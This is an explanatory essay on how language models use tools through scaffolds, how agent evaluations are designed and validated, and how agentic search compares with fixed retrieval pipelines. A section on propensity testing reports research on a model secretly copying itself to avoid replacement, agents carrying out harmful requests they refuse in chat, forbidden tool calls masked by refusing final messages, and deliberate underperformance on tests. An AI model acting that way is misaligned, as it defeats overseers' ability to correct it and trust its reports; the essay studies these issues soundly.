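# Forecasting how future language models will use tools, and whether today's agent evaluations stay valid

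## Language models, tools and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. An agent is a language model together with software that turns some of its output into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. Developers, governments and independent testers give agents tasks, score the results, and use the scores to judge what a model can do and what risks it poses. But each score depends on both the model and the surrounding software, and the software changes within months. Judging whether an old score still holds, or what a later model would score, therefore requires forecasting how models will use tools as well as how capable they will be.

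### How a text generator comes to act

A model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It generates them one at a time, each based on the preceding text that fits in its context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Text outside the window has no influence on what the model writes next. Two of the models that Starace (2026) compared in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* had windows of 200,000 tokens.

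A language model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is output in an agreed format that names the tool and supplies its inputs. A tool here means anything outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine, a file editor or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Writing the call does not itself open a file or send an email. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic tells programmers who build on its Claude models that "the model never runs anything on its own."

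Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* describes how the Qwen3 models call tools. Special tokens mark where a tool call begins and ends. When the model produces the closing token, the program running it stops generation, reads the tool's name and inputs, and runs the tool. The program then adds the tool's output, such as a search result or an error message, to the end of the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's version also gives each call an identifier so that results can later be matched to calls, as its *Handle tool calls* explains.

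The scaffold is the program that runs the loop, offers the tools and manages what text the model receives. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses that term and counts the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails as parts of the harness.

A model receives a tool's interface but not the code behind it. The interface consists of the tool's name, its inputs and the way results come back. One operation can have several interfaces. To change a line in a file, for example, a model might write a shell command or call an editing tool with separate fields for the file, the old text and the new text. The shell lets the model do almost anything, but it gives the scaffold only a string of characters, in the same format whether the command lists a folder or deletes it. The editing tool only edits files but, as Anthropic points out, it gives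 the scaffold labelled inputs that it can log, block or check, for instance by rejecting an edit to a file that has changed since the model last read it.

Models learn to write tool calls in several ways. The simplest is to put instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here transcripts of successful tool use. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the choices in those attempts more probable. Developers need a way to check the outcome, but they do not have to write out the right sequence of actions. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research and computer use, so by then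 tool use was part of a model's training as well as something users could add in the prompt.

### One repair job, step by step

Suppose a Python project contains a function that counts the days in a hotel booking. One test fails, and the agent must fix the function without changing the test. The scaffold gives the agent a shell and a file editor.

The scaffold begins by sending the model a single block of text containing general instructions, descriptions of the two tools, and the task. The model writes a sentence of reasoning ("I should reproduce the failure first") and a shell call with the command to run the tests. It then stops writing, and the scaffold extracts the command and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a mistake does no harm. The output shows that the function returned 2 when the test required 3.

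The connection to the model is stateless, so the scaffold now sends everything again, with the call and its output added at the end. Anthropic notes that the model has no access to earlier turns unless the scaffold includes them in the new request. The model requests the contents of the file, and the scaffold returns them. In the next turn the model writes an edit that adds the missing day. The editor returns a success message, or an error if the old text in the call does not match the file, in which case the model can try again. The model runs the tests again, they pass, and it outputs a message that the job is done.

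Scaffolds differ in how a model signals that it has finished. In the basic loop that Anthropic describes, the run ends with the first response that contains no tool call. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. Its *ReAct Agent* page explains that models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to write it. Inspect's standard agent therefore loops until the model calls a special "submit" tool, and if the model merely stops calling tools, the scaffold sends a message urging it to proceed or submit. If our agent read the file, wrote "I will now fix the function" and stopped, Anthropic's basic loop would end the run with the bug still in place, while Inspect would send that message and continue the run.

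A scaffold can also end a run when the agent reaches a set limit. The options in the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Basics* include caps on messages and tokens. The cap on tokens, called the token budget, is the most text, counted in tokens, that an agent may read and write on one task before the scaffold stops it. When METR, a research organisation that measures what agents can do, compared scaffolds on two models, it initially gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million.

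Budgets that large can exceed a 200,000-token window largely because the transcript is re-sent to the model every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-turn run ends with a transcript of 50,000 tokens, well inside the window. But the model processes 1,000 tokens in the first turn, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000. For *n* turns of *k* tokens, the total is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In this example, a budget that counts re-read text would run out about 25 times sooner than one that counts only new text. METR warns in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that differences between scaffolds and between developers' APIs can make direct comparisons of token usage misleading.

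Long tasks can also fill the context window. By default, Inspect's agent then stops, but an evaluator can have it drop roughly the oldest 30% of the conversation and continue, or turn on compaction, which shortens what the model receives. Wolfe lists the usual methods: replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, deleting old tool results, or having the agent keep notes in a file and read them when needed. Each of these methods can lose an important detail, such as a line of an error message, while stopping the run leaves the task unfinished.

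### ReAct and Triframe

The loop in the repair job is roughly the one from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". The agent takes one action, reads the result and repeats.

In ReAct's formal description, an agent at step *t* has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) that gives the probability of each possible next action. The possible actions form a set A, which in the paper's question-answering experiments had three members: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and everything the agent does afterwards depends on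 it. For example, writing "The function leaves out the last day" doesn't change the code, but it may make the right edit more probable.

The original ReAct agent was modest by later standards. Yao and colleagues mostly used a model without further training, gave it one to six worked examples, and stopped it after seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not help. They also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 transcripts that ended in correct answers. Current versions keep the loop of reasoning and acting but change most of the rest. Inspect's version gives the model a general instruction to reason before acting, offers whatever tools the evaluator chooses, and can run for as long as the limits allow. The UK AI Security Institute recommends it as the baseline for judging more complicated agents, and says that hand-built agents often struggle to beat it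 across varied tasks.

Triframe is METR's own scaffold design, and it adds a deliberation step before every action. METR describes an advisor that considers strategy, several actors that each propose an action, and several raters that compare the proposals. The actors run in parallel, as do the raters, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated proposal. In the repair job, the advisor might recommend reproducing the failure before changing anything. One actor might then propose running the tests, another opening the file, and a third making an edit straight away. The raters would presumably rank the edit last. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers), and considers the scaffold suited to reasoning models generally.

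Triframe's extra steps let it discard a bad action before executing it, whereas ReAct discovers the mistake afterwards. This should help most when actions are limited or hard to undo, and least when the agent can freely rerun a test. The extra steps also use more tokens. With three actors and two raters, each executed action takes six model outputs instead of one. Token use also depends on the developer's programming interface. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interface it used had no setting for requesting several outputs at once, so each action consumed more tokens, and METR raised the token budget to 32 million per attempt to compensate. Starace calls Triframe a "single-model plan-and-vote loop", and raters that run on the same model as the actors may well share their mistakes and fail to catch them.

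(Starace's own experiment includes a scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, which his registered plan labelled "triframe-style". It is a different design, in which the rater reviews progress on the task and does not choose among proposed actions, and he renamed it for that reason.)

### What a forecast of tool use is about

"Models will use the web more" could mean that developers will give more models access to it, that models will access it in a new way, or that models will get better at finding things there. The first is a prediction about which tools models will have, the second about the interface, and the third about how well models will use their tools, and each needs different evidence.

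People largely decide which tools a model has. A company may deny its agents a shell for security reasons, however skilled the model would be with one, and an evaluator may withhold web access so that the agent cannot look up the answers. The interface depends on engineering and on what the developer trained the model on. Only the last prediction, about proficiency, concerns the model's ability in the usual sense, and evaluators can measure that ability only through a particular interface.

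A forecaster can easily be right about how models will use tools and wrong about the tools themselves. Someone who read the ReAct paper in 2022 might have predicted that models would keep consulting outside sources between steps of reasoning, which they have. The same person might have expected them to keep using the paper's own commands, such as a search that returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page. Yao and colleagues deliberately made that interface weak to force the model to reason its way to the right page, and it is a poor guide to the web search that developers now supply ready-made.

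Anthropic publishes fixed interfaces for a few common tools, including a shell and a text editor. It says Claude calls these more reliably than equivalent custom tools because it was trained on thousands of successful runs that used those exact interfaces. This is a vendor's claim, published without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. If it holds, a model's skill with a tool depends partly on which interface its developer chose for training, and an evaluator who offers the same tool through an unfamiliar interface will partly measure how well the model handles that unfamiliarity.

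### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools, scaffold, compute or fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. By this definition, Triframe and the message that prompts a stalled agent to continue are both elicitation.

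The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it achieves with better elicitation. If s(m, e) is the score of model m under elicitation set-up e, and an evaluator used e₀ when a better set-up e₁ exists, the gap is s(m, e₁) − s(m, e₀). Nobody knows the best possible set-up, so any gap that researchers report is relative to the alternatives they tried, and a wider search could find a larger one. The reported gap can also be too large by chance. If a team tries twenty set-ups and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck, unless the team repeats the winning set-up on fresh tasks.

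The guidelines of METR (2024) are still the most useful account of how a set-up can hold a model back. They sort failures by how easily further work would remove them. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability and can be removed with a small, general fix. For example, the scaffold might cut off half the task description by mistake, or the model might explain how a human could repair a booking function instead of repairing it, or submit its edit without running the tests although most of the budget remains. "Real" failures have no obvious fix. The model might misunderstand how the function treats bookings across a month's end, even when given better instructions. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two, because a change that helps on one kind of task hurts on another. An instruction to check every step might fix the failure on the booking function but exhaust the token budget on a task fifty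 times as long.

METR described these categories as informed guesses. It had not tested whether they form natural groups, and the boundary between them surely moves as people learn what can be fixed. But the categories do explain how two teams can get quite different scores for the same model without either miscounting. One team may have found and removed spurious failures that the other left in, or the two may have made opposite choices on a tradeoff.

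Some of the difference is chance. A model usually picks each token at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore specifies six independent runs of every task. Repeated runs average out this randomness within one set-up, but they cannot correct for the effects of the set-up itself. When METR moved its tasks from its own evaluation software to Inspect, two of the five models it compared task by task did significantly worse. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes this to the scaffold and its prompts.

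## What an agent evaluation is meant to show

Suppose a company tests an agent on 40 repair jobs in projects built on an obscure software library. The agent has a shell and a file editor but no web access, so it cannot look up the library's manual, and it completes two of the jobs. This result describes only those 40 runs, but people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, and the possible conclusions depend on very different assumptions about tools.

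Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators define what they want to estimate before choosing a method. They adapt this rule from international guidelines for clinical trials. They show that some common evaluation methods can, with high probability, rank the worse of two models first, even when the real difference is large. People usually use an agent's score to draw one of five conclusions.

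### Five conclusions and what upsets them

The narrowest conclusion from an agent evaluation is that *this agent can, or cannot, do X today*. A better scaffold built by someone else doesn't affect that conclusion. The score misleads if the company deploys a slightly different agent, for instance by turning on web search after the test, or if the websites and programs that the tools reach have changed since.

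A regulator may want to know whether a model is unable to do X with any existing scaffold. A single scaffold that lets the model do X would disprove that claim. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites a scaffold that raised the share of o1-preview's solutions beating the median human from 13.6% to 59.1% on a set of machine-learning contests.

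Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs an even stronger claim, that the model will not be able to do X during its time in use. This claim must also cover scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Even if the model doesn't change, users can connect it to new tools, and falling prices can let them run it for ten times as long. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote in a call for proposals in early 2025 that capability evaluations are "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development."

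A test of whether *model A is better than model B* may use a scaffold that favors one of them, even though both face the same tasks. A's developer may have trained it on the editing tool that the test supplies, while B may make small formatting errors that a strict parser rejects. Changing the tool interface could then reverse the ranking without any change to either model.

Finally, someone may fit a line through several models' scores and conclude that capability is growing at a given rate. If the testers improved their scaffold between one model and the next, the slope also reflects those improvements. Keeping the scaffold fixed doesn't entirely solve this, because newer models may have learned to work through other interfaces. The old scaffold would then hold them back more than it held back earlier models, and the slope would be too shallow.

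### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and nearly worthless for another. The company's score of two out of 40 is good evidence that its agent cannot do these jobs today, provided the company deploys the agent as tested. It is very weak evidence about what the model will be able to do over the next two years, because someone could give the model a search tool, and it could then find the manual with a single query.

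Psychologists have long used the related idea of construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl formalised (*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, 2026). A questionnaire on extraversion has it if people who score high also behave like extraverts. Open Philanthropy asked the same of agent benchmarks, saying that high scores should go with high real-world performance and low scores with poor performance. Agent benchmarks are especially prone to fail the second condition, because a capable agent can score low just for lack of a tool. Many benchmark developers don't check either condition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

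### Why a failure proves less than a success

Let s(m, e) again be the score of model m under set-up e, and let τ be the score that counts as being able to do X. The model can do X if s(m, e) ≥ τ for at least one e, so one good set-up proves it. Showing that the model cannot do X would require s(m, e) < τ for every e, and the evaluator has tried perhaps three. Researchers therefore often read capability results as lower bounds, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note.

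How much more informative success is than failure depends on the conclusion. If the claim is only about the agent as tested, e is fixed, and repeated failure is about as informative as repeated success. Success is also weaker evidence if the model saw the answer in training or got lucky. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, on pass@10.

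Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Under this definition, a lucky success doesn't show that an agent has a capability. The definition also gives another reason to distrust failures, because a model that refuses a task or deliberately does badly scores zero whatever its ability.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless wanted evaluations to establish reliable upper bounds, but only "within available budgets". If the spending limit is B, the claim is that s(m, e) < τ for every set-up e costing at most B. An evaluator still can't try all of these set-ups, but can search them seriously.

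### The case for one shared framework

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, that an agent's score should reflect only the model. They describe other things that currently affect the score, beginning with the service that runs the model. Google's interface may filter part of a prompt that OpenAI's accepts, and Microsoft's cloud service may reject a request that OpenAI would have handled with the same GPT model. In the results, either event looks the same as incompetence by the agent. Runs can also differ when the model's randomness is set to zero, because tiny rounding differences can change a token, and one changed token can lead to a quite different run over a long task.

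System prompts vary just as much. General-purpose agent software tends to come with long prompts containing many rules about planning and tool calls, while many benchmarks supply a short prompt written for their own tasks. Scaffolds also differ in how they present earlier steps to the model. Some label actions, results and errors separately, while others run them together, making it harder for the model to work out what went wrong.

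Even a tool's data types can distort an evaluation. If a benchmark defines a tool whose input is a dictionary of arbitrary values, OpenAI's interface returns an error, while Google's accepts it. A comparison of models that relied on this tool would partly measure compliance with an interface.

An agent's environment (the files, websites and databases it acts on) can change even if nobody edits the test. BrowseComp, a test of web-browsing agents, used the live web. BrowseComp-Plus, a later version that uses stored copies of pages instead, found that a substantial portion of the original tasks had become unsolvable because sites had disappeared or gone out of date.

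Zhu and colleagues propose to standardise nearly all of this. A benchmark would consist of instructions, tools written to a common Python format, and a version-controlled environment with stored pages in place of the live web. Every model would run in the same open-source agent software, and they suggest the smolagents package. Graders would compare the final state of the environment with the state that a known correct solution produces, and would also record tokens, time and steps. Failures would be sorted into one shared set of categories. Benchmarks now use different ones, such as "Wrong Decision" in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and "Context Limit Exceeded" in AgentBench, so their failure counts can't be combined.

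They also want every benchmark to use pass@k with the same k. That would make scores comparable, but pass@k is an odd choice for a measure they describe as "robustness-aware", because it gives full credit even if only one of the k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten would score almost 100% on pass@10, but would complete ten attempts without a failure only about 35% of the time.

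The paper answers three objections. The first is that shared software favours agents that resemble today's over unconventional designs. Zhu and colleagues reply that the framework should keep expanding and should standardise only the interfaces that evaluation needs. The second is that real agents work in changing conditions, which a frozen sandbox removes. They concede this and describe the sandbox as a controlled test that complements real deployment. The third concerns the Model Context Protocol, an existing standard for connecting models to tools. They point out that it specifies the form of a tool call but not how to judge what the agent did.

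The reply on innovation is weak, because a framework that keeps expanding will lose comparability with its own earlier versions unless somebody reruns the old models. The paper also reports no experiments of its own showing how much each source of variation matters. The aim of equal conditions is itself a problem, since running every model in smolagents may suit some models much better than others. The proposal would therefore help most with comparing models and keeping a test repeatable. It would help little with estimating what a model could achieve with any existing scaffold, or with next year's, because that requires varying the scaffold, which the framework holds fixed.

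### From what a model can do to what an agent will do

Evaluators also want to know whether an agent would do something harmful when it is able to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call such tendencies propensities, and they criticize questionnaire-style assessment, the way of measuring them that takes the fewest resources. The tester describes a situation in a few lines and asks the model what it would do or which action is right. One item in TrustLLM, a well-known set, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child "safe and entertained".

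We can learn about agents from a model's responses to descriptions of situations only if those responses carry over to its behaviour in real situations once it has a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption "Scaffold-generalization" and give four reasons to doubt it.

A model answering a questionnaire and a model acting as an agent get different inputs, which the paper illustrates with two versions of one scene. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. In the agent's version, the replacement comes up in a cheerful email about a product update, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chat about research papers. Nobody asks a question, so the agent would have to notice that there was a decision to make. The outputs differ too, because an agent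 has no menu of options and can cause harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. An agent also gets feedback and adjusts over many turns, while a questionnaire usually takes a single answer. The scaffold changes the processing inside the loop by adding memory and prompts to plan.

Some of the evidence is indirect, such as the many findings that models change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. Comparisons of chat and agent behaviour provide more direct evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

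*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat still act on them when given tools. It put matched requests to five open models, once in plain chat and once with tools such as one for wire transfers. It then measured the share of harmful requests refused in chat on which the same model, given tools, made a call that broke a fixed rule. This share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's result is misleadingly low because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and it broke a rule every time it did.

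Their figures also imply that Llama-3.1-70B made an unsafe call on about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat, against 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen3-14B the rates were about 62% and 52%. A refusal in chat therefore helped predict whether the agent would act safely, a fair amount for Llama and not much for Qwen, but in neither case was it enough to certify that the agent was safe. When the models had tools, the prompts named specific ones, and the chat prompts did not, so the wording changed along with the access to tools. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

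Stronger models also show the split, at least under adversarial prompting. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly with prompts designed to get around their safety training. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message. Even when the models were explicitly instructed to check that each action was authorised, 219 such cases remained. These were a small minority, since the design allotted roughly 4,500 adversarial runs to that instruction, but a tester who read only the final messages would have counted every one as safe. Newer models may do better. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made none of the substantive tool calls that the benchmark examines for this mismatch.

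In two studies, language models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on nine behavioural evaluations and found a correlation of 0.04 between what models said about themselves and what they did. Seeing the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models showed little knowledge specific to themselves. In agentic tests the models saw only the opening state, which makes prediction harder. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.09 between questionnaire answers and human ratings of behaviour, although models were somewhat better at reporting how wordy they are.

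Blandfort and Pawar also list several studies that point the other way, in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings, among them Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models through four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds. A ReAct scaffold and a multi-agent one each left the pooled score within two percentage points of the score without a scaffold. A third scaffold, map-reduce, split each question among several calls to the model and usually lost the answer options. It lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, and on one benchmark it changed two models' scores by large amounts in opposite directions. These results suggest that a model's answers can stay much the same under a scaffold that leaves the question intact, but because the benchmarks consist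 of questions, they don't show whether the model's actions match its answers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say that whether the assumption is true is an "open empirical question". They accept questionnaires for narrow risks that arise in chat. For agents, they want an assessment's developers to show that it works by training models to have a known bad tendency and checking that the assessment detects it under a variety of scaffolds. Passing this check would be evidence that the assessment is valid, but it would not show that the assessment catches a model that recognises the test and behaves well during it.

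## Predicting how models will find information

The company with the obscure software library gave its agent no manual. If it reran the test with one, it would have to decide how the agent finds the right page. In 2023 a program outside the model normally chose the passages, but now, in 2026, the model often runs the search itself. Researchers have measured both arrangements, so retrieval (finding the text a model needs) is a good first case for asking how much of a later scaffold a forecaster can infer from a present one.

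### The fixed pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching outside text and putting it in the prompt before the model answers. Lewis and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and the version common in 2023 and 2024 ran in a fixed order. A program first splits every document into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the program embeds it too, fetches the chunks with the nearest vectors and pastes them into the prompt. The language model then answers once.

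In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) built an index of 500-token chunks that overlap by 50 tokens, represented each chunk as a vector of 1,536 numbers, and retrieved ten chunks per search. They compared the question's vector with each chunk's by cosine similarity, cos(q, d) = q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A search about calling off a stay can therefore return a passage about cancelling a booking, even though the two share no important words.

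The pipeline's main weakness is that the model sees only what the program fetched. If a chunk ends just before the manual lists a function's exceptions, the model answers without them and cannot fetch the next chunk. Searching by similarity of meaning also works poorly for exact names. Developers added parts to deal with such failures, and Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline with the usual ones in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* A router decides whether the question needs a search. A rewriter drafts a hypothetical answer and searches with that, because a draft looks more like the target passage than a question does. A re-ranker, another small model, then sorts the fetched passages by relevance. The order of the steps is fixed.

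### Search run by the model

In agentic search, the model gets a search tool and decides how to use it. It writes a query, reads the results, tries different words or opens a document, and stops when it judges that it has enough information. *WebGPT* (2021), now of historical interest, was an early model that used a browser to answer questions, and the ReAct agent followed in 2022.

The French developer Mistral gives an example in *Agentic Search. More accurate and efficient results from your AI systems* (2026). A user asks for total US defence spending over the calendar months of 1953. One search of old Treasury bulletins returns tables arranged by fiscal year, with figures only for January to June. A fixed pipeline would have to answer from those tables. The agent searches again with "November December 1954" added, finds a bulletin from February 1954 that lists all twelve months, opens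 the page and adds up the figures.

In agentic search, the model runs the search, but the tool it calls can vary. It could be the old vector index, a keyword engine, or grep, a decades-old command that prints every line of a file containing a given string or pattern. Arguments about whether "RAG is dead" tend to conflate the change in who runs the search with the change in search tool, though the evidence for each is quite different.

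The case for giving the model control over retrieval is fairly strong. Mistral reports that the open model GLM-5.2 correctly answered 26.7% of 150 questions about company filings with one-shot retrieval, and about 79% when it could query the same index repeatedly. These are a vendor's figures. The one-shot pipeline also used default settings, so a better pipeline would probably have narrowed the gap.

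Ferrazzi and colleagues did test a better pipeline, with mixed results. They scored the fetched documents by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten. In the comparison of query rewording, the agent scored 55.6 and the pipeline 52.8. But on two of the datasets, a pipeline with a re-ranker scored 49.5, while the agent scored 43.9, slightly less than a pipeline with no extra parts. The agent also read 3.3 times as many tokens, wrote 1.9 times as many, and took 1.5 times as long.

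However, that agent searched a second time in only 10% of cases, and about half of the documents it then got were ones it already had. Newer and stronger models persist far more. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and the much weaker Qwen3-32B made fewer than one, although the prompt told both to use the tool. A model that searches only once gains little from being able to search repeatedly. Ferrazzi and colleagues nevertheless found that the agent and the pipeline improved at similar rates across four Qwen3 models of different sizes, so the advantage of agentic search didn't grow as the models improved. Even the largest of the four may have been too weak to show the effect.

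### Text search against vector search

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared grep with vector search inside agents, using 116 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long chat histories. Each of five models ran both in Chronos, a scaffold the team built, and in its own developer's command-line agent (Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI). Search results either appeared directly in the model's context (inline) or went into a file that the model had to open. The table gives the accuracies with inline results.

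| Model | Chronos, grep | Chronos, vector | Developer's agent, grep | Developer's agent, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6% | 76.7% | 55.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 81.9% | 93.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4% | 82.8% | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2% | 62.9% | 87.1% | 67.2% |

Grep did better in all ten pairings, by 11.3 points on average. Changing the scaffold while keeping the model and the search tool moved the score by an average of 11.8 points in either direction. The scaffold therefore mattered about as much as the search method, but much of its average effect came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost around 30 points in Claude Code. Without Haiku, the averages are 11.9 points for the search method and 7.1 for the scaffold.

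Grep's advantage disappeared when the search results went into files. Averaged over the ten pairings, grep scored 72.5% and vector search 72.4%. With grep, GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, although the search itself was the same. Sen and colleagues suggest that the model now had to find, open and interpret a file, and that some scaffolds handle those extra steps unreliably.

The exact numbers aren't very reliable. Every Chronos run began with 15 results from vector search, even in the condition labelled grep-only. A second experiment in the same paper repeated what seems to be the same inline condition and got very different scores. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with grep in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, grep led in the first experiment, but vector search led in the second, by 89.7% to 78.5%. The paper doesn't explain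 the discrepancy, which is larger than the average effect of either the search method or the scaffold. The questions also suit grep, as Sen and colleagues acknowledge, because many answers are dates, counts or names that appear word for word in the conversation. The paper still shows that grep can compete with vector search in an agent, but anyone who quotes a result for either method should name the scaffold.

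### Direct corpus interaction

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, went further and removed the index. In what they call direct corpus interaction, the documents are stored in ordinary files and the agent explores them with terminal tools. It can grep for a phrase, list files by name, read a few lines around a match, or write a short script. They tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% correctly with a vector index and 80.0% with terminal tools, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016.

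The two agents ran in different scaffolds, and the one with terminal tools used Claude Code, so some of the 11 points may come from the scaffold. A smaller test used GPT-5.4 nano and a minimal scaffold on 100 questions. An agent with only grep and a file reader scored 61% and cost less per question than an agent with the vector index, which scored 45%. Giving the first agent a full shell raised its score to 73% but nearly tripled its cost.

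Terminal tools did not help by finding more of the right documents. Sonnet with terminal tools got 176 questions right that Sonnet with the index got wrong, but in 142 of these the index had found at least one document containing the answer. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how precisely each agent located the useful part of a document. A passage of *a* segments from a document of *b* segments scores max(1 − log *a* / log *b*, 0). In a 100-segment document, a one-segment passage scores 1, a ten-segment passage scores 0.5, and the whole document scores 0. The nano agent averaged 0.484 with terminal tools and 0.217 with the index, even though it found only 28% of the documents containing the answer with terminal tools and 57% with the index.

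Part of this may simply be because the benchmark's standard search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each document, while an agent with a terminal can read the rest. When Chen and colleagues kept the vector index and added only a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Terminal search also gets worse quickly as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of questions dropped by 13.6 points and the agent needed 87 tool calls per question instead of 39. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) objects that the approach assumes the relevant documents can be stored on a local disk, which is often impossible when a collection is huge or keeps changing.

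### Where an index still wins

The clearest result in favour of an index comes from Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, who asked four models 720 questions about 15 Python projects. The models answered 65.2% correctly with a vector index and 46.2% with grep-style exploration. Every model did better with the index, by margins ranging from under 6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to almost 50 for Gemini 3 Flash. A correct answer cost 32 cents with the index and 74 cents without it.

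This result doesn't favor the old pipeline, because the agent with the index ran a ReAct loop, chose its own queries and read whole files about as often as it searched. The other agent differed in structure as well as in its search tool. Its planner handed the exploration to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model with its own context, which sent back only a summary. This keeps raw search output out of the planner's context, but 41.8% of that agent's failures came from the hand-off between the two, and in nine out of ten of those it still gave a fluent answer. If every hand-off failure had instead produced at least a partly correct answer, the agent's failure rate would have dropped from 34% to 20%, slightly below the 22% of the agent with the index. The study did not include an agent that used grep without delegating, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to grep.

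Embedding all 15 projects in the study cost less than a dollar, so an index can be cheap to build. Keeping it up to date is harder, because a stale index gives wrong answers that are hard to notice. The study avoided this problem by using fixed snapshots.

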